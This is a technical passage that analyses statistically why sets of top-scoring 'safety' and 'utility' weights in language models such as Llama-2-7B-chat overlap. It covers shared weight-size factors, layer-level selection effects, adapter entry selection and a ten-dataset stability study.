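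The overlap therefore approaches zero as the cutoff shrinks, although it stays at twice the chance level. A unit usually reaches the top of the safety ranking because its safety factor is very large, and that factor is unrelated to its utility factor. The shared factor R only makes both scores somewhat more likely to be high. In general, the ratio of overlap to chance is the average of R² divided by the square of the average of R. If R were the size of a normally distributed weight, the ratio would be about 1.6.

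**Normal log-scores.** Finally, suppose the logarithms of R, X and Y are independent normal variables with equal variance. The logarithms of the two scores are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.5, because R contributes half the variance of each. The overlap fraction is 24% at a cutoff of 5%, about 5 times chance, and 13% at a cutoff of 1%, about 13 times chance.

The shared and task factors have equally heavy tails here, and the overlap tends slowly to zero as the cutoff f shrinks. In a worked example with this model, Engelke and colleagues find that the share of units in both sets shrinks roughly as f^(4/3). The overlap fraction therefore falls roughly as f^(1/3), while its ratio to chance grows roughly as f^(−2/3). At a cutoff of 0.1%, the overlap is only about 5%, but more than 50 times chance.

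| Shared factor and task factors | Overlap at 20% | Overlap at 5% | Overlap at 1% | Ratio to chance at 5% | Ratio to chance at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto (a = 1), exponential | 50% | 50% | 50% | 10 | 50 |
| Pareto (a = 2), exponential | 32% | 25% | 25% | 5 | 25 |
| Exponential, Pareto (a = 1) | 39% | 10% | 2% | 2 | 2 |
| Log-normal, log-normal | 44% | 24% | 13% | 5 | 13 |

At a cutoff of 20%, the overlaps are fairly close, and heavy-tailed task factors give more overlap than a Pareto shared factor with a = 2. At 1%, the four overlaps range from 2% to 50%. Using several cutoffs therefore gives a much better idea of how the two rankings are related among the most important units than using only one.

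With normal log-scores, a smaller k gives a smaller overlap and a larger ratio to chance on the same data. Neither change means the relationship is different at 1%, since the correlation is 0.5 throughout.

### The pattern in Llama-2-7B-chat

The overlaps calculated from Wei and colleagues' table of cutoffs follow this pattern closely. A jointly normal model with a correlation of 0.82, chosen to match the overlap at 5%, gives about the same values.

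| Cutoff | Overlap in Llama-2-7B-chat | Overlap in the normal model |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 40% |
| 4% | 49% | 50% |
| 5% | 52% | 52% |
| 6% | 54% | 53% |

So the fourfold rise in the ratio to chance as the cutoff tightens from 6% to 1% doesn't show that safety and utility are more entangled among the most important weights. If anything, the overlap at 1% is slightly lower than a constant correlation would produce.

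The table is also evidence against one simple explanation of the overlap, that a few inputs are so large on any text that their columns fill both sets. If 20 such columns reached the top of every row for both behaviours, they would fill about a tenth of each row's 205 places at a 5% cutoff, but half of its 41 places at 1%. The overlap would then tend to rise as the cutoff shrank, but in the table it falls.

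The correlation of 0.82 could come from weight sizes, from inputs that are moderately large on all text, or from weights that both behaviours need. The fit cannot separate these because they all enter the model in the same way.

### How heavy the tails of the weights are

Whether a real model is closer to the Pareto case or the normal one depends partly on its weights. Wei and colleagues studied the chat version of Llama-2-7B. In the base model, most weights closely follow a normal distribution. *WaterSIC* (2026) compared each type of matrix with its best-fitting normal distribution. For the MLP matrices and the attention value and output matrices, the share of weights below any given value differed from the normal prediction by less than one percentage point. The query and key matrices had slightly heavier tails.

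In *A Two-Parameter Weibull Framework for Diagnosing Transformer Weight Distributions*, Ding (2026) found a similar division across 12 models. The MLP weights had a near-normal shape in all of them, while the query and key weights departed from it, most strongly in the two OLMo models. Ding's fits leave out the largest and smallest 10% of weights in each matrix, so they don't cover the weights that would be in the top 5% by size.

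Ding looked at the largest weights separately in eight of the models. In a typical layer, the largest weight was about 7 to 28 times the 99th percentile, depending on the model, and in one OLMo layer it was 107 times. For normally distributed weights, the ratio would be about 2. *Multi-Bitwidth Quantization for LLMs Using Additive Codebooks* (2026) also reports heavier tails than normal in Qwen models, with an excess kurtosis between 0.7 and 6.1. Kurtosis measures how much of the spread comes from extreme values, and a normal distribution has an excess of 0. These heavy tails are compatible with the near-normal fits, because a few isolated weights can raise the kurtosis considerably without affecting the rest of the distribution.

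A few isolated weights, however extreme, have almost no effect on the overlap at a 5% cutoff. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) ran 1,000 text samples through OLMo-1B, and the same nine weights were among those producing the largest activation spikes in every sample. These weights would very probably be in both top-k sets. But the top 5% of a model with 1.28 billion weights contains about 64 million weights, so nine more shared ones make no visible difference.

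The same study shows that a weight's size is a poor guide to its importance. Deleting weights that earlier work had identified as critical increased OLMo-1B's perplexity by a factor of more than 3,000. In five other models, deleting weights chosen only for their size had no measurable effect.

For most matrices, then, weight size is a light-tailed shared factor. If the weights are normally distributed and the task factors are independent and exponential, the overlap formula gives about 16% at a 5% cutoff and 6% at a 1% cutoff. These overlaps are about three and six times chance, but well below the 52% and 37% in Llama-2-7B-chat. Weight size could explain more of the overlap if the task factors varied less than exponential variables do, since constant task factors would make the two sets identical. Otherwise, the rest must come from something X and Y have in common.

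### Inputs that are large on any text

Researchers have known about unusually large activations since a 2021 study of GPT-2, according to the history in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* by Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026). Later work named the most extreme ones "massive activations" and traced many of them to individual weights. Massive activations can be 1,000 to 10,000 times the typical size in a layer, and *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025) notes that they can stay nearly constant across inputs.

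Shi and colleagues traced massive activations through Qwen3-4B. The activations appear on the first token at one layer and persist through the later layers. From that layer on, the first token's internal representation has nearly the same size and direction whatever the task.

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* that a single input channel of one MLP block triggers massive activations. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, this channel had a value of 8.8 on the first token of a random sequence, while every other channel on that token stayed below 2. The block's output then contained massive activations. The channel's position is fixed for each model, and the pattern held in all six models they examined. Random tokens have no meaning, so an activation they trigger is not specific to safety or utility.

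The effect on an overlap depends on which tokens enter the score. Wei and colleagues compute Wanda norms over the response only, which leaves out the first token and most of its massive activations. SNIP gradients include contributions from every token that affects the response, so the first token can influence both tasks' rankings.

Channels that are large on many tokens matter more for Wanda. *OCGQuant* (2026) shows them in Qwen3-8B, where the largest inputs to one MLP matrix stay in the same few channels across many tokens. *HiFA4* (2026) comes close to measuring the shared factor directly. For each of eight prompts, covering code, mathematics, factual questions, dialogue and narrative, it selected the 5% of channels in the first layer with the largest activations. The average Jaccard index between prompts was between 0.68 and 0.89 in the five models tested, so two prompts shared roughly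 81% to 94% of their top channels on average, compared with 5% expected by chance. These results cover only the first layer, and the prompts apparently included no harmful requests, but the overlap suggests that much of the input size is common to very different tasks.

Where outlier channels activate depends partly on the text. *Coverage-Based Calibration for Post-Training Quantization via Weighted Set Cover over Outlier Channels* (2026) found that code activates them mainly in early attention layers, a pattern quite unlike that of ordinary language, while multilingual text activates them in middle layers. Refusals and Alpaca answers are both mostly ordinary English prose, so their inputs are probably more alike than those of code and prose.

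Models also differ in how extreme their channels are. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a single channel in LLaDA-8B with activations up to five times as large as those of the next largest channel. In Llama-3.1-8B, the five largest channels are of similar size, and which one is largest changes from layer to layer. The same link between safety and utility could therefore produce different overlaps in the two models.

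### When the task factors are related

The three cases assume that X and Y are independent, but real task factors may not be. A refusal and a recipe both have to be grammatical, so weights used for grammar will have large gradients for both. This shared use raises the overlap, but weight size also raises it, even when the two behaviours don't use the same weights.

The task factors could also be opposed, if the weights that matter most to refusals matter least to ordinary answers. Engelke and colleagues give a formula for a Pareto shared factor that allows for any relation between X and Y. The limit of the overlap fraction is

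E[min(X^a / E[X^a], Y^a / E[Y^a])]

If X and Y are identical, this equals 100%. For exponential task factors and a = 1, it is 50% when X and Y are independent, and 1 − ln 2, or about 31%, when they are as opposed as possible, with the largest X paired with the smallest Y and so on down the list.

At a cutoff of 5%, an overlap of 31% is about six times what uniform chance would give, even though the task factors in this example are exact opposites. The more suitable baseline is the 50% overlap expected when two tasks share the weight-size factor but have independent task factors. The observed overlap is well below that, so the two behaviours are unusually separate. In a real model, random sets matched on weight magnitude can approximate this baseline.

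The example also assumes that R is independent of X and Y. Training adjusts each weight according to its gradients, so large weights may have systematically larger or smaller gradients than small ones. The basic form of Breiman's lemma doesn't cover this dependence, although *A Breiman's theorem for conditional dependent random vector* (2024) extends it to some dependent factors. If large weights tended to have small gradients for both behaviours, the two effects would partly cancel, so weight size would produce less overlap than the example suggests.

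## Global and per-layer selection: how layer size and score scale inflate overlap

In the constructed example, every unit's scores came from the same distributions. In a real network, typical scores differ between layers. If the same layers score high for both behaviours, ranking all the model's units together raises the chance overlap above f. A study of adapters shows how large this effect can be and what it cannot explain.

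### Adapter entries selected for three maths datasets

Fine-tuning all the weights of a language model takes a lot of memory and computation. An adapter reduces both by leaving the model's weights fixed and training a small number of added ones. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), each weight matrix W gets two thin matrices, A and B, and its output for an input x becomes Wx + BAx. A reduces x to r numbers, and B expands them to the full output size. For a matrix of 1536 by 1536 weights and r = 32, B has 49,152 entries, about 2% as many as W. At the start of training, A is random and B is zero, so the adapter has no effect.

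Sehanobish and Lovering froze A and trained only k entries of B, to find out whether it matters which k. They ran 50 examples through the model before training and scored each entry as

score = | average over the examples of ∂L/∂B_ij |

An entry scores high if its gradients are large and mostly have the same sign. The score leaves out the entry's own size, because every entry of B is still zero, so a SNIP score would be zero too. The weight's own size, which was the shared factor in the constructed example, therefore cannot cause overlap here. Sehanobish and Lovering then ranked the entries of all layers in one list and kept the top k.

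Which entries were trained made a large difference in reinforcement learning. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 9.5% before training, 9.8% after training 10,000 random entries, and 64.2% after training the 10,000 top-scoring ones. But the random entries came from all layers in proportion to their size, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of choosing entries from the effect of choosing layers. Separating them would take a random set with the same number of entries in each layer as the top-scoring set.

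The scores are uneven within layers. In Qwen2.5-3B and 7B, the top 0.1% of a layer's entries held 4–8% of the layer's gradient energy (the sum of squared gradients), about 40 to 80 times the share of a random subset of the same size. Some concentration is inevitable because the subset consists of the largest values. If the gradients were normally distributed, the top 0.1% would hold about 13 times the random share. The observed concentration is three to six times that.

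The selected entries are also spread unevenly across layers. With k = 10,000, the first five layers supplied 70–98% of the selected entries, though they hold only 14% of B's entries in the 3B model and 18% in the 7B model. A smaller peak appeared near the output.

For Qwen2.5-1.5B, Sehanobish and Lovering compared the sets selected on three collections of maths problems: GSM8K, MATH (competition problems) and NuminaMath. B has 20.6 million entries in this model, so the overlap expected by chance is k/20.6 million. The last column below uses the average of the three overlaps.

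| k | Chance | GSM8K and MATH | GSM8K and NuminaMath | MATH and NuminaMath | Ratio to chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 21.1% | 22.1% | 16.7% | 4,100 |
| 5,000 | 0.024% | 29.7% | 29.1% | 28.2% | 1,200 |
| 10,000 | 0.049% | 29.6% | 29.8% | 29.6% | 610 |
| 50,000 | 0.24% | 29.5% | 30.9% | 32.1% | 130 |
| 500,000 | 2.4% | 35.6% | 35.8% | 37.3% | 15 |

The paper's appendix summarises these results as overlaps of 21–30%, hundreds of times above chance, which fits the middle rows. Its main text gives an overlap of about 30%, or 12 times chance. The factor of 12 comes from dividing an overlap typical of sets of 5,000 to 50,000 entries by the chance level for sets of 500,000.

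As the number of entries increases from 5,000 to 50,000, the overlap hardly changes while the chance level rises tenfold. In the constructed example, this happened when the two scores shared a heavy-tailed factor. Differences in scale between layers could be part of such a factor.

### Why one ranking favours some layers

Small differences in gradient scale between layers lead to large differences in the share of entries that pass a common threshold. If two layers have normally distributed gradients and one has four times the spread of the other, a threshold that 0.1% of entries pass in the layer with the smaller spread is passed by 41% in the other. The effect is milder with heavier tails but still large. For scores that follow a power law with index 2, sixteen times as many entries pass in the layer with the larger scale. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, for example, the average gradient was about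 four times as large for the value matrices in attention as for one of the MLP matrices.

Layer size may be one cause. Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues (2020), in *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow*, wanted to explain why pruning an untrained network sometimes deletes an entire layer, usually the largest. Their argument concerns synaptic saliency, their term for each weight multiplied by its gradient, with the sign kept.

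Take a neuron with the input sum z = Σ w_k x_k, and let R be the loss. The gradient for w_k is x_k × ∂R/∂z, so the saliencies of the incoming weights add up to z × ∂R/∂z. The outgoing weights all multiply the neuron's output φ(z), and their saliencies add up to φ(z) × ∂R/∂φ(z). If φ is the ReLU function, which keeps positive inputs and sets negative ones to zero, the two totals are equal. Every neuron thus passes on the same total that it receives, and in a simple network every layer has the same total, C. The average in a layer of N_l weights is

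average saliency = C / N_l

A layer with ten times as many weights as another has a tenth of the average saliency, so a global ranking keeps a smaller share of its weights.

The proof requires an activation function like ReLU, for which φ(z) = φ'(z) × z, and a layer whose weights exactly separate the network's input from its output. It also applies only to signed saliency. SNIP takes absolute values, so positive and negative scores no longer cancel and the totals can differ. But Tanaka and colleagues found that average SNIP scores were close to inversely proportional to layer size in an untrained VGG-19 image classifier. This held even with batch normalisation, which breaks the conservation law.

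Language models meet few of these conditions. Many use smoother activation functions than ReLU. Skip connections carry the signal past each block, so one block's weights no longer separate input from output. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) examines the corresponding total for activations, each multiplied by its gradient, and proves that two parts of a transformer change it. Attention heads generally add a term to the total, and layer normalisation reduces it almost to zero, because a normalised output barely changes when all its inputs grow by the same factor.

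A related law applies to the weights themselves. Tanaka and colleagues showed that, in a simple fully connected network, training in very small steps changes the sum of squared weights by the same amount in every layer. Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025), in *Transformative or Conservative?*, determined which of these laws still hold in modern networks. A law still links query matrices to key matrices, and value matrices to output matrices. But in convolutional networks with skip connections, they proved that no such law links the neighbouring matrices on either side of a connection. Their analysis of transformers leaves out normalisation. They also ran numerical tests on a two-layer linear network and an attention layer with a simplified version of Adam, the type of optimiser used to train most language models. They found no conserved quantity except in the trivial case of one-dimensional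 matrices.

Conservation therefore explains why gradient scores depend on layer size in simple networks, but it gives no reliable prediction for a language model. It also doesn't explain the adapter results, because all layers of these models have the same number of adapter entries, so size cannot explain why selection favors early layers. Within a layer, the B matrices for the query, attention output and last MLP matrices are also equally large, yet on MATH they supplied 0.5%, 59.9% and 0.1% of the selected entries in Qwen2.5-7B.

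### The stratified expectation

Whatever the cause of the uneven selection, its effect on chance overlap is easy to calculate. Let layer l have N_l units, of which a_l are in one top-k set and b_l in the other. If the choice within the layer is random, the earlier formula applies there, and the sets share a_l × b_l / N_l units on average. Adding up the layers gives

expected shared units = Σ a_l b_l / N_l

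Suppose a model has a million weights and both sets contain 1% of them, or 10,000. A group of layers with 100,000 weights supplies half of each set. The expected overlap is 5,000²/100,000 = 250 weights in this group and 5,000²/900,000 = 28 in the rest. The total is 278 weights, or 2.78% of each set, compared with 1% under the uniform null.

More generally, let s be the group's share of all weights, and let a now stand for the share of each top-k set that comes from the group. The expected overlap fraction is f times

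a²/s + (1 − a)²/(1 − s)

| Group's share of all weights (s) | Multiplier if it supplies 50% of both sets | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8 | 8.1 | 10 |
| 1% | 25 | 81 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 250 | 810 | 1,000 |

The multiplier cannot exceed 1/s. It is 1 when the group supplies its proportional share, and it can fall below 1 if the sets for the two behaviours are concentrated in different layers. If half the units in one set come from the 10% group and none in the other do, the expected overlap is 0.56 times f.

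When the two sets have the same layer shares, the multiplier also equals 1 + v², where v is the coefficient of variation (standard deviation divided by mean) of the fraction selected in each layer, weighted by layer size. The multiplier can therefore be estimated from pruning studies. *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (2026) used a global ranking to prune two language models and calculated v for the share of weights kept in each matrix. With heavier pruning, v rose from 0.32 to 0.86 in LLaMA-3.2-3B and from 0.46 to 0.98 in LLaMA-2-7B. If the matrices were equally large, the multiplier would rise from 1.1 to 1.7 and from 1.2 to 2.0, respectively. Global ranking of ordinary weights may therefore only double the chance overlap at moderate cutoffs, although the trend suggests a larger effect for smaller sets.

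How many weights are selected from each layer can matter more than which ones. In *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) pruned untrained image classifiers with SNIP and other methods, then randomly shuffled which weights were kept within each layer. After training, the shuffled networks were at least as accurate as the unshuffled ones. Two SNIP sets from such a network could overlap well above f even though only their layer proportions affected accuracy. The same shuffle lowered accuracy when networks were pruned by magnitude after training, so this result doesn't carry over to trained models.

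### How much of the adapter overlap comes from layers

Qwen2.5-1.5B has 28 layers with equally large adapters. If both sets came entirely from the same layer, the chance overlap would be 28 times the uniform value, so concentration in the same layers cannot alone explain an overlap hundreds of times that value. For chance overlap to reach 610 times the uniform value, as observed at k = 10,000, both sets would have to lie within the same 0.16% of the entries, which is less than a twentieth of one layer.

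Concentration in particular matrices can increase the overlap further. The smallest B matrices in this model, those for keys and values, have 8,192 entries each. Two random sets of 1,000 entries from the same matrix would share 12% of their members on average. The observed overlap at k = 1,000 is 17–22%, so a preference for certain layers or matrices cannot explain all of it.

A stratified expectation for the larger sets requires the number of selected entries in every matrix, which Sehanobish and Lovering do not give for the 1.5B model. For the 3B and 7B models, they give shares by matrix type. In the 7B model, value matrices have about 1% of the entries but supplied 21% of the set selected on MATH and 39% of that selected on GSM8K. Applying the formula by matrix type gives a multiplier of about 9 for the 3B model and 12 for the 7B model. Concentration in the early layers contributes a factor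 of roughly 4 to 8. If the two effects multiply, the total is between 30 and 100.

With a multiplier in this range, the expected overlap at k = 10,000 would be 1.5% to 5%. The observed 30% is still 6 to 20 times as high, so most of the overlap at this cutoff probably comes from something finer than layers and matrices. The evidence for this is much weaker at k = 500,000, where the overlap is only 15 times the uniform value and a moderate preference for the same matrices could account for much of it. The multiplier is probably lower for sets this large, because the most favoured matrices run out of parameters to select, but checking this would require the counts for each matrix.

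In other models, concentration alone can raise the chance overlap a few hundredfold. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, about 90% of the selected entries came from a single MLP matrix in an early layer. The B matrix there has about 98,000 entries. If two sets of 10,000 entries both drew 9,000 from it at random, they would share 8% of their entries, about 200 times the overlap expected under uniform selection.

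The finer structure may not be specific to maths either. As with ordinary weights, all the entries in a row of B share one factor, the effect of that row's output on the loss. Outputs that matter on any text will therefore have high-scoring entries for every dataset. The other factor is the input from A. Sehanobish and Lovering added random noise to A and repeated the selection on the same data. With noise twice as large as A, the new set still shared 27% of its entries with the old one in the 1.5B model, and 42% in the two larger models. Much of the selection evidently doesn't depend on the exact values of A, perhaps partly because it favours certain outputs.

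Two independent samples from the same dataset gave sets that shared 95% of their entries. The 30% overlap between datasets is far above chance but also far below 95%, so sampling noise alone doesn't explain the difference between the sets. Sehanobish and Lovering interpret the overlap as a stable, task-general subnetwork. It does support a common core of entries, but about 70% of each set is different for another maths dataset.

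### Other selection groups and what they hide

Researchers can avoid uneven layer shares by changing how they rank, but every alternative discards some information about the behaviours.

One reason to rank weights globally is that differences in score between layers may reflect real differences in importance. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) argues that scores which approximate the change in the model's total loss are comparable across layers, so a single threshold puts the selected weights where they matter most. SNIP scores are of this kind, at least approximately. Wanda scores estimate the effect on the output of one matrix, and a change of a given size may matter a great deal in one layer and hardly at all in another, so there is little reason to rank Wanda scores globally.

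Ranking within each layer makes the chance level exactly f again, because both sets take the same fraction of every layer. However, it can hide differences in which layers the two behaviours depend on. Suppose refusals depended only on the first half of a network and ordinary answers only on the second. The global top-k sets would be disjoint. Per-layer ranking would add weights to each set from the half that the behaviour doesn't use, where the scores may reflect little more than weight size. The two sets could then overlap considerably.

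Ranking within rows, as in the Llama-2 study, also hides differences between outputs. It is impossible for very small sets, because 10,000 adapter entries is only about one for every 65 rows.

Overlap also depends on whether weights are ranked within rows or within columns. Sun and colleagues tried ranking within columns, where all Wanda scores share the same input norm, so only weight size determines the order. In their test, Wanda, magnitude pruning and a third method all produced the same pruned LLaMA-7B model, with a perplexity of 8.86. Safety and utility sets chosen by ranking Wanda scores within columns would therefore overlap 100%, whatever texts were used to compute the scores. Ranking the same scores within rows can give quite different sets.

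Another option is to rescale the scores, for example by dividing each one by its layer's mean, and then rank them globally. This removes differences in scale between layers but keeps differences in the shape of their score distributions, so a layer in which a few units stand out can still supply more of the set. It also limits how much of the set can come from one layer, since at most one in twenty of a layer's units can score above 20 times the layer's mean. If one layer really matters ten times as much to refusals as another, the rescaling hides that difference.

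*TriSP* (2026) uses z-scores, which subtract the layer's mean and divide by its standard deviation, because activations and gradients differ in scale with depth. Z-scores give every layer the same mean and spread, but heavy tails distort them. In a layer of 1,000 units, one score 1,000 times the typical value raises the standard deviation to about 32 times that value. A unit that scores 20 times the typical value then has a z-score of 0.6 and will probably miss the cutoff, although it might have passed easily in a layer without the outlier.

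*NIRVANA* (2025) compromises between global and per-layer selection. It ranks all units together but keeps at least one in every layer, and it has an adjustable parameter for the balance between attention and MLP units. When comparing behaviours, that parameter is another choice that can change the overlap. Performance after pruning doesn't clearly favour global or per-layer selection. In *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely*, global allocation gave lower perplexity than equal shares in all ten comparisons on one text collection, but results on another were mixed.

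A better solution for overlap studies is to keep the global ranking, where the scores justify it, and change the null model. The ratio of observed overlap to uniform chance is then the product of two factors, the multiplier from shared layer preferences and the ratio of observed overlap to the stratified expectation. Reporting both shows whether two behaviours use the same layers and whether they use the same units within those layers.

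A shared preference for certain layers must be compared with other tasks before it can be treated as evidence about the two behaviours. In the adapter study, value and attention output matrices supplied 77–81% of the entries selected for maths in Qwen2.5-7B. For Alpaca's general instructions, they supplied 83%, and 99% of the set came from the first five layers. The overlap due to these preferences would therefore probably appear between maths and almost any other text.

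## Ten safety datasets: overlap that rises with the cutoff and falls after utility weights are removed

Comparing safety and utility weights assumes that the safety set would be much the same if it were found using other harmful requests. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, tested this by applying each of the published methods they studied to ten safety datasets. The sets found from different datasets had "low to moderate" overlap, and they concluded that current methods do not identify a stable safety region, a set of parameters that governs a model's safety whichever dataset is used to find it.

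People look for safety regions mainly to protect them, for example by freezing them during fine-tuning. Li and colleagues propose three criteria for a region worth protecting. Changing it should change the model's safety behaviour, changing it should not affect the model's other abilities, and different safety datasets should lead to the same region. Earlier studies had mostly tested the first two.

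### The methods and the measure

Li and colleagues scored individual weights with SNIP and Wanda, the same way Wei and colleagues had. Each of the ten datasets had 128 harmful requests paired with refusals. One dataset came from AdvBench, the source Wei and colleagues used, and the other nine came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a larger collection of harmful questions.

*Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the neuron-level method. A neuron here is a whole row or column of a matrix, and its score for a request is how much the layer's output changes when the neuron is set to zero. A safety neuron must score highly on every request in the dataset. The adapter-level method, *NLSR* (2024), builds an extra-safe reference version of the model and looks for the components responsible for the extra safety. Li and colleagues'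 version defines the safety region as the largest 20% of the entries in the reference model's adapter.

Another method looks for a run of consecutive middle layers. It scales the parameters of some layers up or down and counts how many harmless but alarming-sounding requests the model then refuses. Li and colleagues do not report overlap for this method because they could not reproduce the published refusal counts and the layers with the strongest effect differed between datasets.

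For the rest, they computed a single ten-way IoU, the number of units in all ten sets divided by the number in at least one. They then did the same for the utility-isolated sets.

| Method | Model | Ten-way IoU | After removing utility units |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP, cutoffs of 1% to 9% | Llama-2-7B-chat | 0.29–0.42 | 0.17–0.24 |
| Wanda, cutoffs of 1% to 9% | Llama-2-7B-chat | 0.57–0.72 | 0.27–0.35 |
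| Neuron-level | Llama-2-7B-chat | 0.62 | 0.16 |
| Adapter-level | Llama-3-8B | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| Adapter-level | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| Adapter-level | Mistral-7B | 0.01 | 0.001 |

SNIP and Wanda gave similar results on three other models.

### Compared with 1, or with chance

Li and colleagues judge these values against 1, the IoU if all ten datasets selected the same units. This standard suits their purpose because someone who freezes the weights found with one dataset wants to know whether another dataset would have selected different ones. An IoU of 0.29 means that many weights depend on the choice of dataset.

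An IoU of 1 isn't evidence of a safety region either. Ranking weights by size alone would give ten identical sets, because size doesn't depend on the data. Weight size is probably one reason Wanda looks more stable than SNIP. Even with a score that measures safety, sampling noise would keep the IoU below 1.

Under the uniform null, a unit is in all ten sets with probability q^10, where q is the cutoff, and in at least one with probability 1 − (1 − q)^10. The expected ten-way IoU is therefore about

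q^10 / (1 − (1 − q)^10)

The IoU expected by chance for ten sets is about 10^−19 at a cutoff of 1% and 6 × 10^−11 at 9%. Even at 9%, ten random sets from the 6.5 billion weights in the layers of Llama-2-7B would probably not share a single weight. SNIP's ratio to chance is about 3 × 10^18 at 1% and 7 × 10^9 at 9%, so the ratio is not useful as a measure of agreement. Its chance-corrected IoU is still 0.29 at 1%, because the chance value subtracted is almost zero. Even the lowest result, 0.01 for the Mistral adapters, is about 90,000 times chance.

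A comparison with chance only tests whether the ten rankings have anything in common. They do, because the same weight sizes enter every SNIP and Wanda score. A more informative baseline would be the ten-way IoU of ten harmless datasets, such as collections of cooking or programming questions. If their IoU were also about 0.29, the instability would come from the scoring method and not from safety. Li and colleagues did not run this comparison.

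The adapter results are also harder to interpret because many different pairs of adapter matrices A and B have the same product BA. Two separately trained adapters could therefore change the model identically and still have their largest entries in different places.

### Why ten sets look less alike than two

A ten-way IoU is much harder to keep high than a pairwise one, because each added set can only shrink the intersection and enlarge the union. Suppose ten sets of 100 units all share the same 80 units, and each set's other 20 units appear in no other set. The intersection is 80 units and the union is 80 + 10 × 20 = 280, so the ten-way IoU is 0.29. The pairwise IoU of any two of these sets is 80 / (80 + 2 × 20) = 0.67.

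The true pairwise values for SNIP may be lower than in this example, but not by much. Let each set have k units, with c units in all ten sets and u in at least one. A unit that belongs to m of the sets is shared by m(m − 1)/2 of the 45 possible pairs. For whole numbers, this is never less than 3m − 6, and for a unit in all ten sets it is 45, which is 21 more than 3m − 6. Adding up all the units gives

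sum of the 45 pairwise intersections ≥ 30k − 6u + 21c

When c is 0.29u, the last two terms almost cancel, leaving a small positive remainder. The average pairwise intersection is therefore at least 30k/45, or two thirds of a set, so the average pairwise IoU is at least 0.5.

At least under the SNIP score, the parameter sets found with different safety datasets clearly overlap more with one another than with the set found with ordinary instructions. Two safety sets share at least 67% of their members on average, while the safety and utility sets of Llama-2-7B-chat share 37% at a cutoff of 1%. Comparing the ten-way IoU of 0.29 for the safety sets with the pairwise Jaccard index of 0.23 for safety and utility makes this difference look much smaller.

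The ten safety sets could overlap partly because their datasets contain almost the same polite refusal. SNIP scores come from the loss on the response, and Li and colleagues note that the refusals in their datasets have largely uniform meanings. The overlap may therefore have little to do with harm.

A single unusual dataset can also lower a ten-way IoU. If nine of ten equal-sized sets were identical and the tenth shared half its members with them, the ten-way IoU would be 0.33, although 36 of the 45 pairs would match perfectly. Li and colleagues' pairwise matrices show a milder case of this for the neuron-level method on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. After utility neurons were removed, every pair that included the method's original dataset had an IoU at least 0.10 lower than any other pair's. The other nine datasets all came from PKU-SafeRLHF and were nearly identical in meaning.

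The order in which they added the datasets therefore affected whether the overlap appeared to settle. The final ten-way IoU was 0.19 in either order. Adding one of the nine similar datasets last lowered the IoU by 3.3%, from about 0.20, while adding the original dataset last lowered it by 23.7%, from about 0.25. A flat curve after nine datasets from one source is therefore weak evidence that the overlap would stay the same when data from a second source is added. With only two sources, the study cannot show how the overlap would change as more sources were added.

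### Why the overlap rises with the cutoff

For both SNIP and Wanda, the ten-way IoU rises steadily with the cutoff. The same rise appears if the rankings agree equally well throughout, so it doesn't show that the safety datasets disagree most about the most important weights.

The table compares the results for Llama-2-7B-chat with the normal model of log-scores from the constructed example. The normal model's only adjustable number here is the correlation between any two safety rankings. Matching the IoU at 1% gives a correlation of 0.98 for SNIP and 0.995 for Wanda.

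| Cutoff | Uniform chance | SNIP | Normal model for SNIP | Wanda | Normal model for Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 × 10^−19 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 3% | 2 × 10^−15 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 5% | 2 × 10^−13 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| 9% | 6 × 10^−11 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.68 |

Small disagreements between rankings move weights close to the cutoff in and out of the set, and these weights make up a larger share of a smaller set. In a normal distribution, about 24% of the top 1% lie within a tenth of a standard deviation of the cutoff, compared with 17% of the top 9%. This accounts for the whole rise in overlap for SNIP, while the rise for Wanda is slightly steeper than under the normal model.

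Even a correlation of 0.98 gives an IoU that Li and colleagues reasonably describe as low to moderate. They mention that a safety region may be a rough area with no precise boundary. The SNIP results look much like this, although such an area could reflect weight size and refusal wording as easily as safety.

### What removing the utility weights does

Removing the utility weights lowers the ten-way IoU of the SNIP sets on Llama-2-7B-chat from 0.29 to 0.18, with a safety cutoff of 1% and a utility cutoff of 2%. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to persistent entanglement of safety and utility in the model's parameters. They add that the remaining weights, which should serve only safety, depend heavily on the dataset.

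The effect of the removal on the IoU follows from two proportions. Let x be the share of the common core that lies in the utility set, and y the share of the union that does. The removal leaves c(1 − x) units in the core and u(1 − y) in the union, so

new IoU = old IoU × (1 − x)/(1 − y)

The IoU falls exactly when x is larger than y, meaning the utility set covers a larger share of the core than of the union. A random utility set would cover equal shares of both on average and leave the IoU unchanged. The fall therefore shows that the safety and utility rankings are related, but a shared factor such as weight size is enough to produce this relation. Weights that score high on that factor tend to be in both the core and the utility set, while weights that score lower get into some of the safety lists by chance and are less likely to be in the utility set.

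The normal model can show how large this effect is. We treat every log-score, for the ten safety datasets and for utility, as the sum of one shared factor and an independent remainder. We keep the correlation between safety rankings at 0.98 and set the correlation between safety and utility to 0.80, which gives roughly the 37% overlap in Wei and colleagues' table. The model does not require any weight to serve both behaviours, and the behaviours do not compete in it.

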